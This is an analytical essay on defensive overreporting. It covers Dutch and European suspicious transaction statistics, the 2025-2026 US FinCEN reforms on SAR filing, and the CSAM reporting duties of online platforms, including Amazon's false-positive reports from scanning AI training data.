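The statistics are weaker than the argument. They exclude money transfer firms, which made 88 percent of all Dutch reports in 2007. With these firms included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, largely because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the reporting duty. Excluding them makes sense for studying how banks behave, but more than half of the remaining reports came from dealers in cars, ships, diamonds and other valuables, and banks filed only 5,900. The fixed threshold for cash at banks had also risen from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which alone would have reduced the number of reports.

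Convictions could also have risen because money laundering became a separate offense in the Dutch criminal code only in 2001, and prosecutors would have needed some years to build cases whatever the banks were doing. Unger and van Waarden put the Dutch rate at 15 convictions per million inhabitants a year, five times the American rate. But their total of 1,200 convictions over the six years from 2002 to 2007 works out to about 12 per million a year. The American figure covers only federal courts, although they cite evidence that state courts convict few launderers.

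The share of reports that the Dutch agency declared suspicious also depended on the agency itself, which could match reports against police, tax and social security records. It might therefore recognize a useful report that an agency without that access would miss. This access is an advantage of the Dutch system, at some loss of privacy, but it doesn't show that Dutch bankers were better at choosing what to report.

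Dutch restraint did not last, and as the number of reports grew, the agency declared a smaller share of them suspicious. In 2007 it declared 45,656 of 214,040 reports suspicious, or 21 percent. In 2017 it received more than 360,000 and declared just over 40,000 suspicious, or 11 percent, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual Review 2017* (2018). By 2025 the total had passed 3 million, of which the agency declared about 92,000 suspicious, or 3 percent.

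Much of this growth came from firms other than banks. Payment service providers, which process card and online payments for merchants, filed 1,386,790 reports in 2025, and 90 percent of these had no link to the Netherlands, according to FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). But banks also filed 630,461, more than a hundred times as many as in 2007. They filed about 35,000 per million inhabitants, compared with about 6,500 for American banks, thrifts and credit unions. The gap is partly due to the Dutch agency counting transactions, while a single SAR can cover a long series of them, but Dutch banks can no longer serve as an example of modest reporting.

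According to DNB, the Dutch central bank, banks have since tightened their procedures and report far more, and DNB's own range of enforcement tools has expanded. If tougher enforcement caused the growth, that would support Unger and van Waarden's view that lenient enforcement had kept reports down, but undermine their claim that a country's legal culture is hard to change. Online payments and cheaper monitoring software could also explain part of the growth, and the totals don't separate these causes. In a November 2025 letter to parliament, the finance ministry's treasury department said the government's new policy on money laundering has two main goals, to lower costs for honest citizens and businesses and to raise barriers for criminals (Generale Thesaurie, 2025).

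### More reports and more convictions

A comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of enforcement from their other differences. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) used data from across the European Union to match the number of reports in each country from 2006 to 2014 with laundering convictions over the following one to five years.

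They first treated every country and year as a separate observation and fitted this equation:

convictions = A × reports^β

Both quantities are per 100,000 inhabitants, and A is a constant. If β were 1, doubling the reports would double the convictions. The estimates of β range from 0.27 to 0.49, depending on the time lag and on controls for population, police numbers and the size of the shadow economy. With β at 0.47, a country with twice as many reports has about 39 percent more convictions, so each additional report is associated with fewer additional convictions than the one before.

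This pattern doesn't show that the reports cause the convictions. Jensen and colleagues imagine a country where banks always report 10 percent of launderers and courts always convict 5 percent, with no connection between the two. If the number of launderers rises, both reports and convictions will rise. The researchers therefore also compared each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between legal systems. The relationship remained, but it disappeared when they allowed for a time trend common to all the countries. Both reports and convictions had been rising across Europe, and countries whose reports grew faster did not clearly gain more convictions.

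The result gives officials a reason not to treat a rising number of reports as a success, but it is weaker evidence that additional reports are useless. Conviction figures were missing for more than 40 percent of the country-years, including every year for France, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Like the American prosecution figures, the data also leave out reports that led to convictions only for other crimes. Returns could also diminish because courts and police have a fixed number of staff, even if the reports were as good as ever.

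National totals are a poor basis for comparison because agencies count different things. Ferwerda notes in *Collection of statistics* that concepts and counting rules vary across the EU, with extremely high figures from the Netherlands, Latvia and the United Kingdom. Adjusting for the size of the banking sector doesn't remove the differences. In 2017 the British agency received 47 reports for every €1 billion of bank assets and the Swiss agency 1.7, according to ACAMS's *Suspicious activity reporting varies significantly across Europe*. Differences in crime or in banks' fear of penalties seem unlikely to explain this 28-fold gap alone.

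### The limits of the agencies

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 percent of reports further. EU agencies received almost 1 million reports in 2014, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations*, and the share investigated had barely changed since 2006. BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017) reported that Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, called this consistency the most surprising finding. Europol urged banks to provide better data.

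The stability of the 10 percent figure is some evidence against waste, although critics often cite the figure as proof of it. If the number of reports increased and the share stayed the same, authorities were investigating more reports every year. In the extreme case of Takáts's model, additional reports would have led to no additional useful investigations. However, an investigation that leads nowhere counts the same in this figure as one that ends in a conviction.

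The average also combines reporting systems that aren't comparable. The Netherlands supplied 31 percent of the EU's reports in 2014 and the United Kingdom 36 percent, according to Bijzonder Strafrecht's *65% van meldingen aan Financial Intelligence Units*. The Dutch reports covered "unusual" transactions, which the national agency is supposed to filter before anyone investigates them.

The estimate that 80 to 90 percent of reports have no operational value comes from *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, a 2017 study by Maxwell and Artingstall for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. They took the estimate from interviews with agency heads and did not measure the share themselves. The study covered the United States, Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Canada.

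The interviewees knew the systems well, and the range they gave is close to what Europol's figure would suggest. But they were speaking of active investigations, so their range leaves out the value of later searches. The study also found the authorities partly to blame. According to Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*, the study found that agencies gave banks little useful or timely information about what to look for, and that a shortage of staff and expertise could leave good intelligence unused.

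The UIF, Italy's financial intelligence unit, left more than a third of incoming reports unanalyzed in 2011, but only 7.5 percent in 2012. The agency had installed the new computer system and, between 2009 and 2012, increased its staff from 97 to 121. Banks had not become more selective about what they reported. Anyone who judged the quality of the reports by the share analyzed would have wrongly concluded that it had improved sharply in a year.

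Germany's financial intelligence unit is a more recent example of an agency whose output has not kept up with its intake. It received a record number of reports in 2025 but passed on significantly fewer analyses to other authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026). This could mean that a backlog is growing, that German banks are sending weaker reports, or that the agency has become stricter about what it forwards. Defensive filing would explain only the weaker reports. The agency could find out which explanation is right by having analysts grade a random sample of each year's reports, including those still in the queue, by the same standard.

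## American attempts to reduce defensive filing

American proposals to reduce filing depend on why banks file so much. If the law requires too many reports, Congress or the Treasury can raise the dollar thresholds. If banks think the law requires more than it does, regulators can correct the misunderstanding. But if banks file because they fear penalties, regulators have to change how they supervise and punish them. The Treasury and the bank regulators issued corrections to such misunderstandings in October 2025, and the Treasury proposed limits on punishment in April 2026.

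### Higher dollar thresholds

In the FinCEN simulation that GAO published in 2020, doubling the thresholds to $10,000 for SARs and $20,000 for CTRs cut SARs by only 21 percent and CTRs by 65 percent.

The simulation implies that about 65 percent of CTRs were for $20,000 or less. The threshold excludes fewer SARs partly because a bank adds up related transactions. The restaurant owner's six deposits of $8,000 to $9,500 totaled about $50,000, so a bank that found them suspicious would have to report them under either threshold.

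The actual reduction in SARs could be smaller or larger than 21 percent. Some banks might keep filing voluntarily below the SAR threshold as a precaution. A higher CTR threshold would also change structuring. A customer with $15,000 in cash would no longer have a reason to split it, while one with $50,000 could make deposits of $19,000 instead of $9,000. FinCEN used data from a year when the old thresholds applied, so its figures don't account for how customers would have adapted.

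A higher reporting threshold removes the penalty for missing a small transaction but does not reduce the pressure to report larger ones. It also filters reports by transaction size, although a bank may have much better grounds for suspecting an $8,000 transfer than a $50,000 one.

Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose intelligence, and the IRS figures give this objection some support. In 46 percent of IRS-CI's new cases, the main suspect had a CTR for less than $20,000, which would no longer be compulsory. Some of these suspects may also have had larger CTRs or a SAR, so it is unclear how much intelligence investigators would have lost.

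FinCEN has meanwhile lowered the threshold for CTRs along part of the Mexican border. In September 2026 it renewed an order requiring money services businesses there to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The new order dropped counties in California and Arizona and covers only certain zip codes in Texas and New Mexico. Regulators can therefore adjust a fixed trigger to local risk, which avoids some of the waste of a single national threshold.

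### The October 2025 answers

FinCEN and the bank regulators answered four common questions about SARs on October 9, 2025. Orrick notes that the answers clarify existing obligations and create no new ones. They can therefore reduce filing only where banks or examiners had been applying a stricter standard than the law requires. In FinCEN's press release (2025), Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity."

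The answer on structuring makes it easier for a bank to close an alert based only on amounts close to $10,000. It will not help in every case, because a pattern of such deposits may itself give the bank reason to suspect evasion.

Another answer deals with repeat reports. Earlier guidance suggested follow-up SARs every 90 to 120 days while suspicious activity continued, and banks came to read this as a duty to review every reported account by hand, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The agencies now say these separate reviews are optional. A bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity.

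Banks can still use the follow-up schedule, which the NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, sets out day by day. They can instead file separate SARs on new instances of the activity under the normal deadlines, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

Eliminating every follow-up, correction and amendment would reduce FinCEN's full count for 2025 by only about 15 percent. Labor savings could be greater, because a bank may review an account by hand and find nothing further to report.

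### The cost of deciding not to file

According to the answer, banks need not document a decision against filing, which affects their choice between filing a report and closing a case. Mondaq reports that Hurley had acknowledged in September 2025 industry complaints about having to keep "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions.

Such an expectation can increase filing even if nobody raises the fines. If the bank in Takáts's model must write a memo costing d whenever it doesn't file, its condition for filing becomes:

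β × I₀ × F > c − d

In the earlier example, the bank reports everything once the fine reaches $1,784,000. A $60 memo would lower that threshold to about $714,000. If the memo cost more than the report, the bank would file even without a fine. This is plausible because completing and filing a SAR cost each of the two largest banks in GAO's sample less than $100, and a careful memo could easily cost that much in analyst time.

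Banks may keep writing memos anyway. The agencies' text, as reproduced by America's Credit Unions, says FinCEN has encouraged banks to document these decisions, and any record need not go beyond what the bank's own procedures require. According to PYMNTS, a short statement will usually be enough. In Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, one law firm appears to regard documentation as prudent even though it is optional.

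A compliance officer has good reason to agree. An examiner can still conclude that the bank should have filed, and without a memo the bank will find it harder to defend its decision not to file. The examiner can hardly treat the missing memo itself as a violation, because the agencies that employ the examiners signed the October answers.

### Talking to the customer

Banks may also file because they think the secrecy rules prevent them from asking a customer for an explanation. FinCEN and the bank regulators addressed this in a joint statement on September 2, 2026, which Morrison Foerster summarizes. A bank must not reveal that a SAR exists, but it may discuss the underlying transactions and ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money.

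If the restaurant owner can show that the deposits match the restaurant's receipts, the analyst has a better reason to close the alert than the account history alone. In terms of Takáts's model, the conversation makes the bank's signal more accurate, which widens the range of fines at which the bank reports selectively. Asking the customer works less well when a launderer has a good cover story, and a nervous employee may still avoid asking for fear of revealing a report. The law on secrecy has not changed, so the statement mainly helps banks that had been more cautious than necessary.

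### The April 2026 proposal

In April 2026, the Treasury addressed penalties through a proposed rule that separates the design of a bank's compliance program from its operation (FinCEN 2026). To "establish" a program, a bank would have to base its internal controls on an assessment of its risks, have its compliance officer in the United States, and provide for the usual testing and training. To "maintain" the program, the bank would have to carry it out "in all material respects."

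Once a bank had properly established its program, only a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, rather than an isolated, technical or immaterial lapse, would justify enforcement or major supervisory action under the program rule. FinCEN's examples of more serious failures include repeatedly ignoring signs that the program is deficient and using a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions. FinCEN also acknowledges that no institution can realistically detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

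Bank regulators acting under authority delegated by FinCEN would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice before a major supervisory action, unless an unsafe practice required faster action. They would have to supply the evidence and consider FinCEN's comments, but FinCEN could not veto the action. When deciding on its own actions or reviewing theirs, FinCEN would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement highly useful information or used new analytical tools that produced demonstrable results.

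The rule would make a missed report less likely to contribute to a large penalty, and it would give banks some credit for useful reports. Suppose a bank thinks that each case it closes without filing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a $50 million penalty. The expected cost is $500, so filing a report for $100 is cheaper. If the rule reduced the chance to 1 in a million, the expected cost would fall to $50, and the bank would save money by not filing.

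In 2020 FinCEN considered going further, asking whether to define an effective program partly by whether it gave authorities highly useful information. Under the 2026 proposal, a program is effective if the bank has properly established and maintained it, and usefulness is considered only in decisions about enforcement or supervisory action. This standard is easier to apply, because a bank controls its procedures but not whether an investigator later needs a report. However, it gives banks less reason to concentrate on useful reports.

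The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The comment period had closed on June 9. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the NCUA had proposed matching rules for the institutions they supervise, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after the agency issued the final text.

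### Limits on the protection

The proposal would leave several sources of pressure in place:

- The new limit applies to actions "based on the program rule." The duty to file SARs is in a separate regulation, so a penalty for violating that duty directly would seem to fall outside the limit.
- Criminal liability would not change, so the proposal does not remove the fear of another case like AmSouth's.
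- Examiners could still make informal comments and suggestions without consulting FinCEN. A compliance officer may file more to avoid such comments, even if they never lead to formal action.
- A bank could still face action for failing to establish a program. This includes failing to update its controls after a significant change in its risks.
- The limit covers only banks, a category that includes credit unions. FinCEN asked whether to extend it to other institutions, which also file a large share of all SARs.

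A bank may also find it hard to tell in advance whether a lapse will be seen as isolated or systemic. Banks usually decide how to treat a whole class of alerts, such as small cash deposits by restaurants. If a bank sets the standard too high, it will make the same mistake many times, and an examiner may see a systemic failure. The bank would be safer if its risk assessment explained why that class deserved less attention, but it would still have to persuade the examiner that the assessment was reasonable.

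FinCEN has continued to penalize conduct that the proposed protection would not cover. In August 2026, it imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for willful violations, its largest against a broker-dealer under the BSA. Morrison Foerster describes recent enforcement as focused on willful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders, and this was FinCEN's second action against UBS Financial Services. A well-run bank may therefore have little to fear, but in 2004 bankers reacted strongly to cases that Justice Department officials considered exceptional.

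### The dispute over supervision

In FinCEN's announcement of the proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had asked institutions to measure success by "the volume of paperwork" instead of their ability to stop illicit finance. He had earlier criticized supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation." On this view, banks know their customers better than examiners do and will produce better reports if examiners stop second-guessing them.

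Banks had already rejected FinCEN's milder 2024 proposal that a bank's program should "take into account" higher- and lower-risk customers. Commenters objected that examiners could still punish a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers, and none supported the wording. Under the 2026 proposal, which uses the language of the 2021 law, banks should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers "rather than" lower-risk ones.

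Banks might use this discretion to save money at the expense of detecting crime. FinCEN says it does not intend to allow "paper programs," which meet the requirements in form but don't detect crime. Examiners would still check whether a bank was carrying out its program and providing the resources it had promised. But a bank bears only part of the harm from laundering it fails to report, so it may not spend money where doing so would most benefit the public.

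The Italian inspection study gives this concern some support, because disciplinary action there led to more reports without clearly lowering their quality. If some American banks still report too little, investigators could lose useful reports under weaker supervision. Weaker supervision would do less harm at banks that already file whenever they are in doubt. The proposal applies the same standard of seriousness to both kinds of bank, although FinCEN could treat them differently when it reviews a particular case.

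FinCEN's economic analysis describes the main effects as "reallocative," meaning that institutions would spend about the same in total but on different things. If FinCEN is right, the number of SARs might barely fall while their quality improved, which would help investigators but disappoint banks that want lower costs.

### Feedback to banks

Lighter supervision would allow a bank to drop weak reports, but it wouldn't help the bank identify them. Congress wanted "more routine and systemic" coordination and feedback when it passed the 2021 law. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the April proposal doesn't cover greater openness by law enforcement about how it uses the reports. The proposal also leaves out changes to the reporting requirements for SARs and CTRs.

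Without feedback, banks will struggle to show that they gave law enforcement highly useful information. FinCEN could supply evidence of this when a regulator consults it, and says this is one purpose of the consultation. But the consultation would happen only once a bank already faced major supervisory action, which is too late to help the bank choose what to report.

FinCEN already gives banks general feedback by publishing analyses of the reports it receives. In September 2026, it reported that it had linked about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to online investment scams, based on 33,904 BSA reports. Banks can learn from such an analysis what the reports reveal together, but a particular bank can't learn whether investigators ever opened its reports on small cash deposits.

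FinCEN could give each large bank annual figures by type of report, such as the share that investigators had opened within five years and the share they had found useful in a sample of cases. This would protect individual investigations and allow for reports that become useful late. Small banks file too few reports for individual figures to be meaningful, so FinCEN would have to combine their figures.

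Even good feedback might change little by itself. A bank that learns investigators rarely use a certain type of report still has to worry that an examiner will object if it stops filing them, unless examiners accept low use as a valid reason. A bank that no longer fears examiners but receives no feedback may cut the wrong reports, so the two reforms are likely to work better together.

### Untried remedies and the evidence to look for

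Neither the October answers nor the April proposal imposes any consequence for filing a needless report. The United States has not tried Takáts's fee for each SAR or a penalty for filing without real suspicion. The penalty would be harder to administer than the fee, because someone would have to judge the bank's suspicion by what it knew at the time, not by how the case turned out. More modestly, examiners could criticize poorly founded reports as readily as missed ones, which their checklist already allows.

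Total filings would be a poor test of the reforms because they also depend on crime levels and monitoring software. More specific changes would be better evidence, although each could have other causes.

| Reform | Change we would expect | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on structuring | Fewer SARs based only on cash amounts near $10,000 | Customers use less cash |
| Optional follow-up reviews | Smaller gap between all SARs and original SARs | Banks report continuing activity in new SARs |
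| No duty to document decisions not to file | Banks close more investigated cases without filing | Software selects weaker cases for investigation |
| Limits on action against banks | Bank filings fall relative to those of other institutions | Fraud moves from banks to other institutions |

It is too early to make most of these comparisons. The October answers were in effect for only the last 12 weeks of 2025. The first full calendar year under the final rule would be 2028 even if FinCEN had issued it at the end of October 2026.

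The data would also have to show which reports banks stopped filing. Suppose a group of banks files 10,000 SARs a year and investigators find 1,000 of them useful within five years. After a reform, the banks file 8,000. If investigators find 980 of these useful, the 2,000 dropped reports included only about 20 useful ones. If investigators find 800 useful, the dropped reports were as likely to be useful as the rest, and the reform has reduced reporting without making it more selective.

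## Online platforms that must report child abuse material

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its systems must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress designated for this role. NCMEC receives the reports through its CyberTipline, adds its own analysis and passes them to the police. These reports are probably the closest available evidence on how large technology firms report to the authorities under threat of a fine, and some of the companies covered by the law also rent out computing power.

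### The duty and the fines

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of facts showing an apparent violation to report them as soon as reasonably possible. The provider may also report a violation that seems planned or imminent, but is not required to. The statute does not require providers to monitor their users or search for abuse material, so a platform that never scans its users' files will learn of little that it must report. A bank, by contrast, must monitor its customers' transactions and report any it merely has reason to suspect.

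Providers can be fined only if they knowingly and willfully fail to report. *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), the older text of the U.S. Code, set the maximum fine at $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for a later one. The REPORT Act of 2024 raised these amounts to $850,000 and $1 million for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 and $850,000 for smaller ones. It also required providers to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child over the internet to commit a sexual offense. Reporting these had previously been voluntary.

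The law doesn't fine platforms for needless reports, and a companion section shields them from most lawsuits over the reports they make. The law also lets platforms decide what a report contains. In *Lost and Exploited*, her Senate testimony as an NCMEC vice president, Shehan (2026) complained that platforms need not submit "timely, substantive, consistent information." A platform can therefore avoid the fine for failing to report by filing almost anything, like the bank in Takáts's model. But the threat of a fine is weaker than in banking, because the fine doesn't cover accidental misses and no examiner samples the cases that a platform decided not to report.

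### What the totals count

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That is several times the number of SARs. All but about 170,000 of the CyberTipline reports came from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent more than 75 percent of the reports. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent nearly 11 million, or about half.

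NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it has enough information for the police to act on, which usually means user details, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if it has too little information, or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to two million more than the total number of reports it received, and it does not explain the difference. The share of referrals was therefore between 79 and 88 percent.

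That is a high share for a system with so many complaints about quality, but a referral only has to contain enough information to start work. NCMEC does not publish how many referrals led to an investigation or an arrest. Most reports go abroad. In 2025, 77 percent concerned users outside the United States, and about 1.9 million went to individual American states.

The total depends heavily on what counts as one report. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group, partly because of a new "bundling" feature. When thousands of people share the same viral image, a platform can now put them all in one report. Meta (2026) wrote in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that its use of bundling contributed significantly to the drop. This was the largest fall in the series, and it came in the same year that Congress raised the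 fines. Because bundling changed how reports were counted, we can learn almost nothing from the fall about how companies responded to the higher fines.

The REPORT Act's new categories are more informative. Companies reported child sex trafficking 8,480 times in 2023, when reporting was voluntary, and 105,877 times in 2025. Reports of online enticement rose 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million. These increases show that technology firms respond to a legal duty. Shehan regards the new numbers as a more realistic picture of how many children are being trafficked online. However, NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its counts reflect only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is, and some of the new reports were of little use to the police.

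### Why police struggle to sort the reports

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), published shortly before the REPORT Act passed, is the most thorough study of the system. It draws on dozens of interviews that the Stanford Internet Observatory conducted with people at technology companies, law enforcement agencies and NCMEC. Interviews can show how the system goes wrong but not how often. The Observatory's summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, calls the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" and says it has led to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders. Its main criticism is that officers can't accurately choose which reports to investigate first.

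Suppose two reports each show that somebody uploaded one abusive image. One person shared it in outrage, and the other is abusing a child at home. If the reports contain only the image and an account name, an officer has to investigate both to tell them apart. Grossman and colleagues found three main reasons why officers often can't distinguish such reports: many platforms submit poor reports, NCMEC has been slow to introduce technology that would help sort them, and the law restricts who may look at the files.

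The legal restriction comes from the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company's employee has looked at a file before reporting it, the police can generally open the same file without a warrant. If only software has flagged it, some courts require a warrant first. Similar limits apply to NCMEC, because a federal appeals court has treated it as part of the government for this purpose. A platform that automates its reports to save staff time can therefore create work for the police, who must apply for a warrant before they can see whether the file matters. A platform causes the same delay if an employee checks the file but the platform doesn't record this on the form. Investigators who use SARs avoid this problem because a bank must hand over the supporting documents on request.

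The Fourth Amendment also helps explain why Congress has not ordered platforms to search. If a company searched on the government's orders, a court might treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence from trial.

### Amazon's million false positives

Amazon's reports about its AI training data are the clearest case of overfiling by a technology company. Amazon reduced each image it collected from the public web to a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse material. It removed the flagged images and sent about 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025 through an account called Amazon AI Services. Amazon and all its subsidiaries had sent 64,195 reports in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story.

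An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives. The reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said NCMEC had told Amazon that the reports were unusable. Amazon replied that it did not have information about the images' origin because of how it had obtained the data.

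Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that when its staff eventually reviewed the images from 1,098,047 detections, 4,376 were abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6 percent as false positives. Without the retracted reports, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would be about 20.3 million, slightly lower than the 2024 total instead of higher.

This looks very much like defensive filing, but the fines do not explain it well. They apply only to a company that knows of abuse material and willfully fails to report it, so Amazon risked no fine for an accidental miss. It is also doubtful that loose software matches, which were wrong 249 times out of 250, give anyone "actual knowledge" of a crime, so Amazon probably filed far more than the law required.

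A likelier explanation is that Amazon used the same filter to clean training data and to report crimes. A low threshold makes sense for cleaning data, because wrongly discarding an innocent picture does almost no harm when there are vast numbers of others, but it is a poor threshold for reporting crimes. Once software both raised the alerts and filed the reports, no analyst reviewed the alerts before filing and could notice that nearly all of them were wrong.

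Checking the images would not have been expensive for a company of Amazon's size. At one minute per image, it would have taken about 18,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine people.

Other AI developers had the same duty and faced the same fines. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan training data and had reported what they found. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts just over 12,000 reports of material in training data from companies other than Amazon, so Amazon sent about 90 times as many as all the others combined. McNulty said the other companies' reports included details that made them usable. This suggests that the design of a company's detection system can matter far more than the penalty it faces.

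The damage to police work was probably limited, because the reports came from a separate account and officials could set them aside. But nobody could tell the 4,376 real cases from the rest until Amazon reviewed them. The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's count of reports connected to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, and Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how journalists took the early figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

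### Meta and the police

Meta's reports have caused more trouble for investigators, because many of them concern conversations between real users, and someone has to decide whether a child is in danger. At a 2026 trial in New Mexico, state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that federal reporting law was to blame for the company's overreporting of potentially useless tips.

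NCMEC had similar complaints. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarizes a letter in which NCMEC identified problems of quality or consistency in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on enticement and trafficking. NCMEC received about 1.5 million reports in these two categories from all sources, so the problem reports may have made up around four fifths of them. The REPORT Act had just made reporting in both categories compulsory.

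Some of these complaints concern software that estimates users' ages. Meta reports a suspicious conversation when the software estimates that a participant who claims to be an adult is a minor. Police told Meta that the reports did not explain why it believed the user was a minor, and that without an explanation they could not persuade judges to let them demand the user's records. Meta has since added an explanation, at least 30 messages from the conversation, and a label for cases where the software's estimate is the only indication that the user is a child.

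Meta also places some of the blame on NCMEC. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a lower-priority category for sexual messages to a child without aggravating factors. Reports in this category were not supposed to go directly to the specialized police task forces, but Meta discovered four months later that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Meta wrote that fixing the error cut the number of reports other than CSAM reaching the task forces by about 45 percent. Meta has an interest in sharing the blame, but if its figure is right, NCMEC's error accounted for almost half of those reports.

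Sinha's explanation is only partly convincing. The REPORT Act did make Meta report more kinds of conduct. But by August 2026 Meta had changed its process to ensure that the conduct it reported met the legal threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. This implies that Meta had been reporting conduct below the threshold, which the law did not require. A company might do that out of fear of the law, as banks say they do, or because its software cannot apply the threshold accurately.

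If Meta feared liability, the fines in section 2258A may not have been its main concern. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state won a $942 million judgment against Meta in a case about its product design and deceptive statements. Filing many reports did not protect the company. Hughes (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* that the jury heard Meta had sent an overwhelming number of tips while groomers could still reach children on its platform.

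### Eight companies under pressure

In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that together sent 81 percent of the reports in 2025. He asked each company for an explanation. The table combines the complaints with the changes NCMEC described to him in August.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints | Changes by August 2026 |
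|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Weak reports on enticement and trafficking; duplicates; violent content unrelated to children | Checks against the legal threshold; more context for police |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Amazon AI Services | about 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | Human review before filing; web addresses of sources |
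| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Too little substance in reports of chats | More chat history; evidence that the offender knew the child's age |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | No account or location details in reports of chats; adult and gore content | Account and location details; less unrelated content |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | More than 90 percent initially unusable for lack of user details | Past reports resubmitted with user details |
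| Grindr | over 111,000 | Location in only 4 percent of reports, down from 35 percent in 2024 | About 7,000 reports resubmitted and 54,000 more promised |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Child victims not identified; few reports of groups that push children to harm themselves | Better identification of victims and of these groups |

Only some of these reports described innocent activity. Grindr's and X.AI's reports may well have concerned real offenders, but the police could not find them. Roblox seems to have reported too little of one serious kind of abuse, judging by how many reports NCMEC received about it from the public. As in banking, a company can file many reports and still miss important cases.

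Congress did not change the law or the fines between April and August, yet NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. The committee credits its own inquiry for the improvement. But some of the changes began earlier. X.AI resubmitted its reports after NCMEC took its complaint to X Corp., which runs the social network X, and NCMEC had noticed better reports from Amazon and Grindr in the first months of 2026. NCMEC has not published figures on how much more often the police can now act on the reports.

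Even so, public criticism of bad reports appears to have worked without a legal penalty for them. NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports mostly lack a location, so journalists and senators can see them. Outsiders can't criticize a bank's reports this way because SARs are secret. Shehan wants Congress to go further and pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would require platforms to submit better information.

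### Fear, software and forms

Fear of liability probably contributed to the poor reports from Meta and Amazon, but both companies cited the law or caution when explaining their own reports. A better test would compare how companies facing different maximum fines behaved after 2024. The REPORT Act set higher maximums for services with at least 100 million monthly users, so researchers could compare companies just above and below that threshold. The sample would be small because few companies file in large numbers.

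Automated detection explains more of the volume. It produced Amazon's false positives, Meta's disputed guesses about age, and a burst of duplicates when Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram in 2025. With automation, an additional report takes the sender almost no effort, which in Takáts's model makes a company more willing to file on weak evidence. A single bad setting can also produce a million bad reports before anyone notices. But software can also reduce the number of reports, as bundling did. Discord now combines its reports into 12-hour batches, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

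Reports lack information mostly because the forms do not require it and platforms do not make the effort to include it. X.AI had the user details but had not sent them. Requiring basic fields would have prevented this more directly than any change in the fines, but it would not have helped with Amazon's reports, because Amazon had not kept the information.

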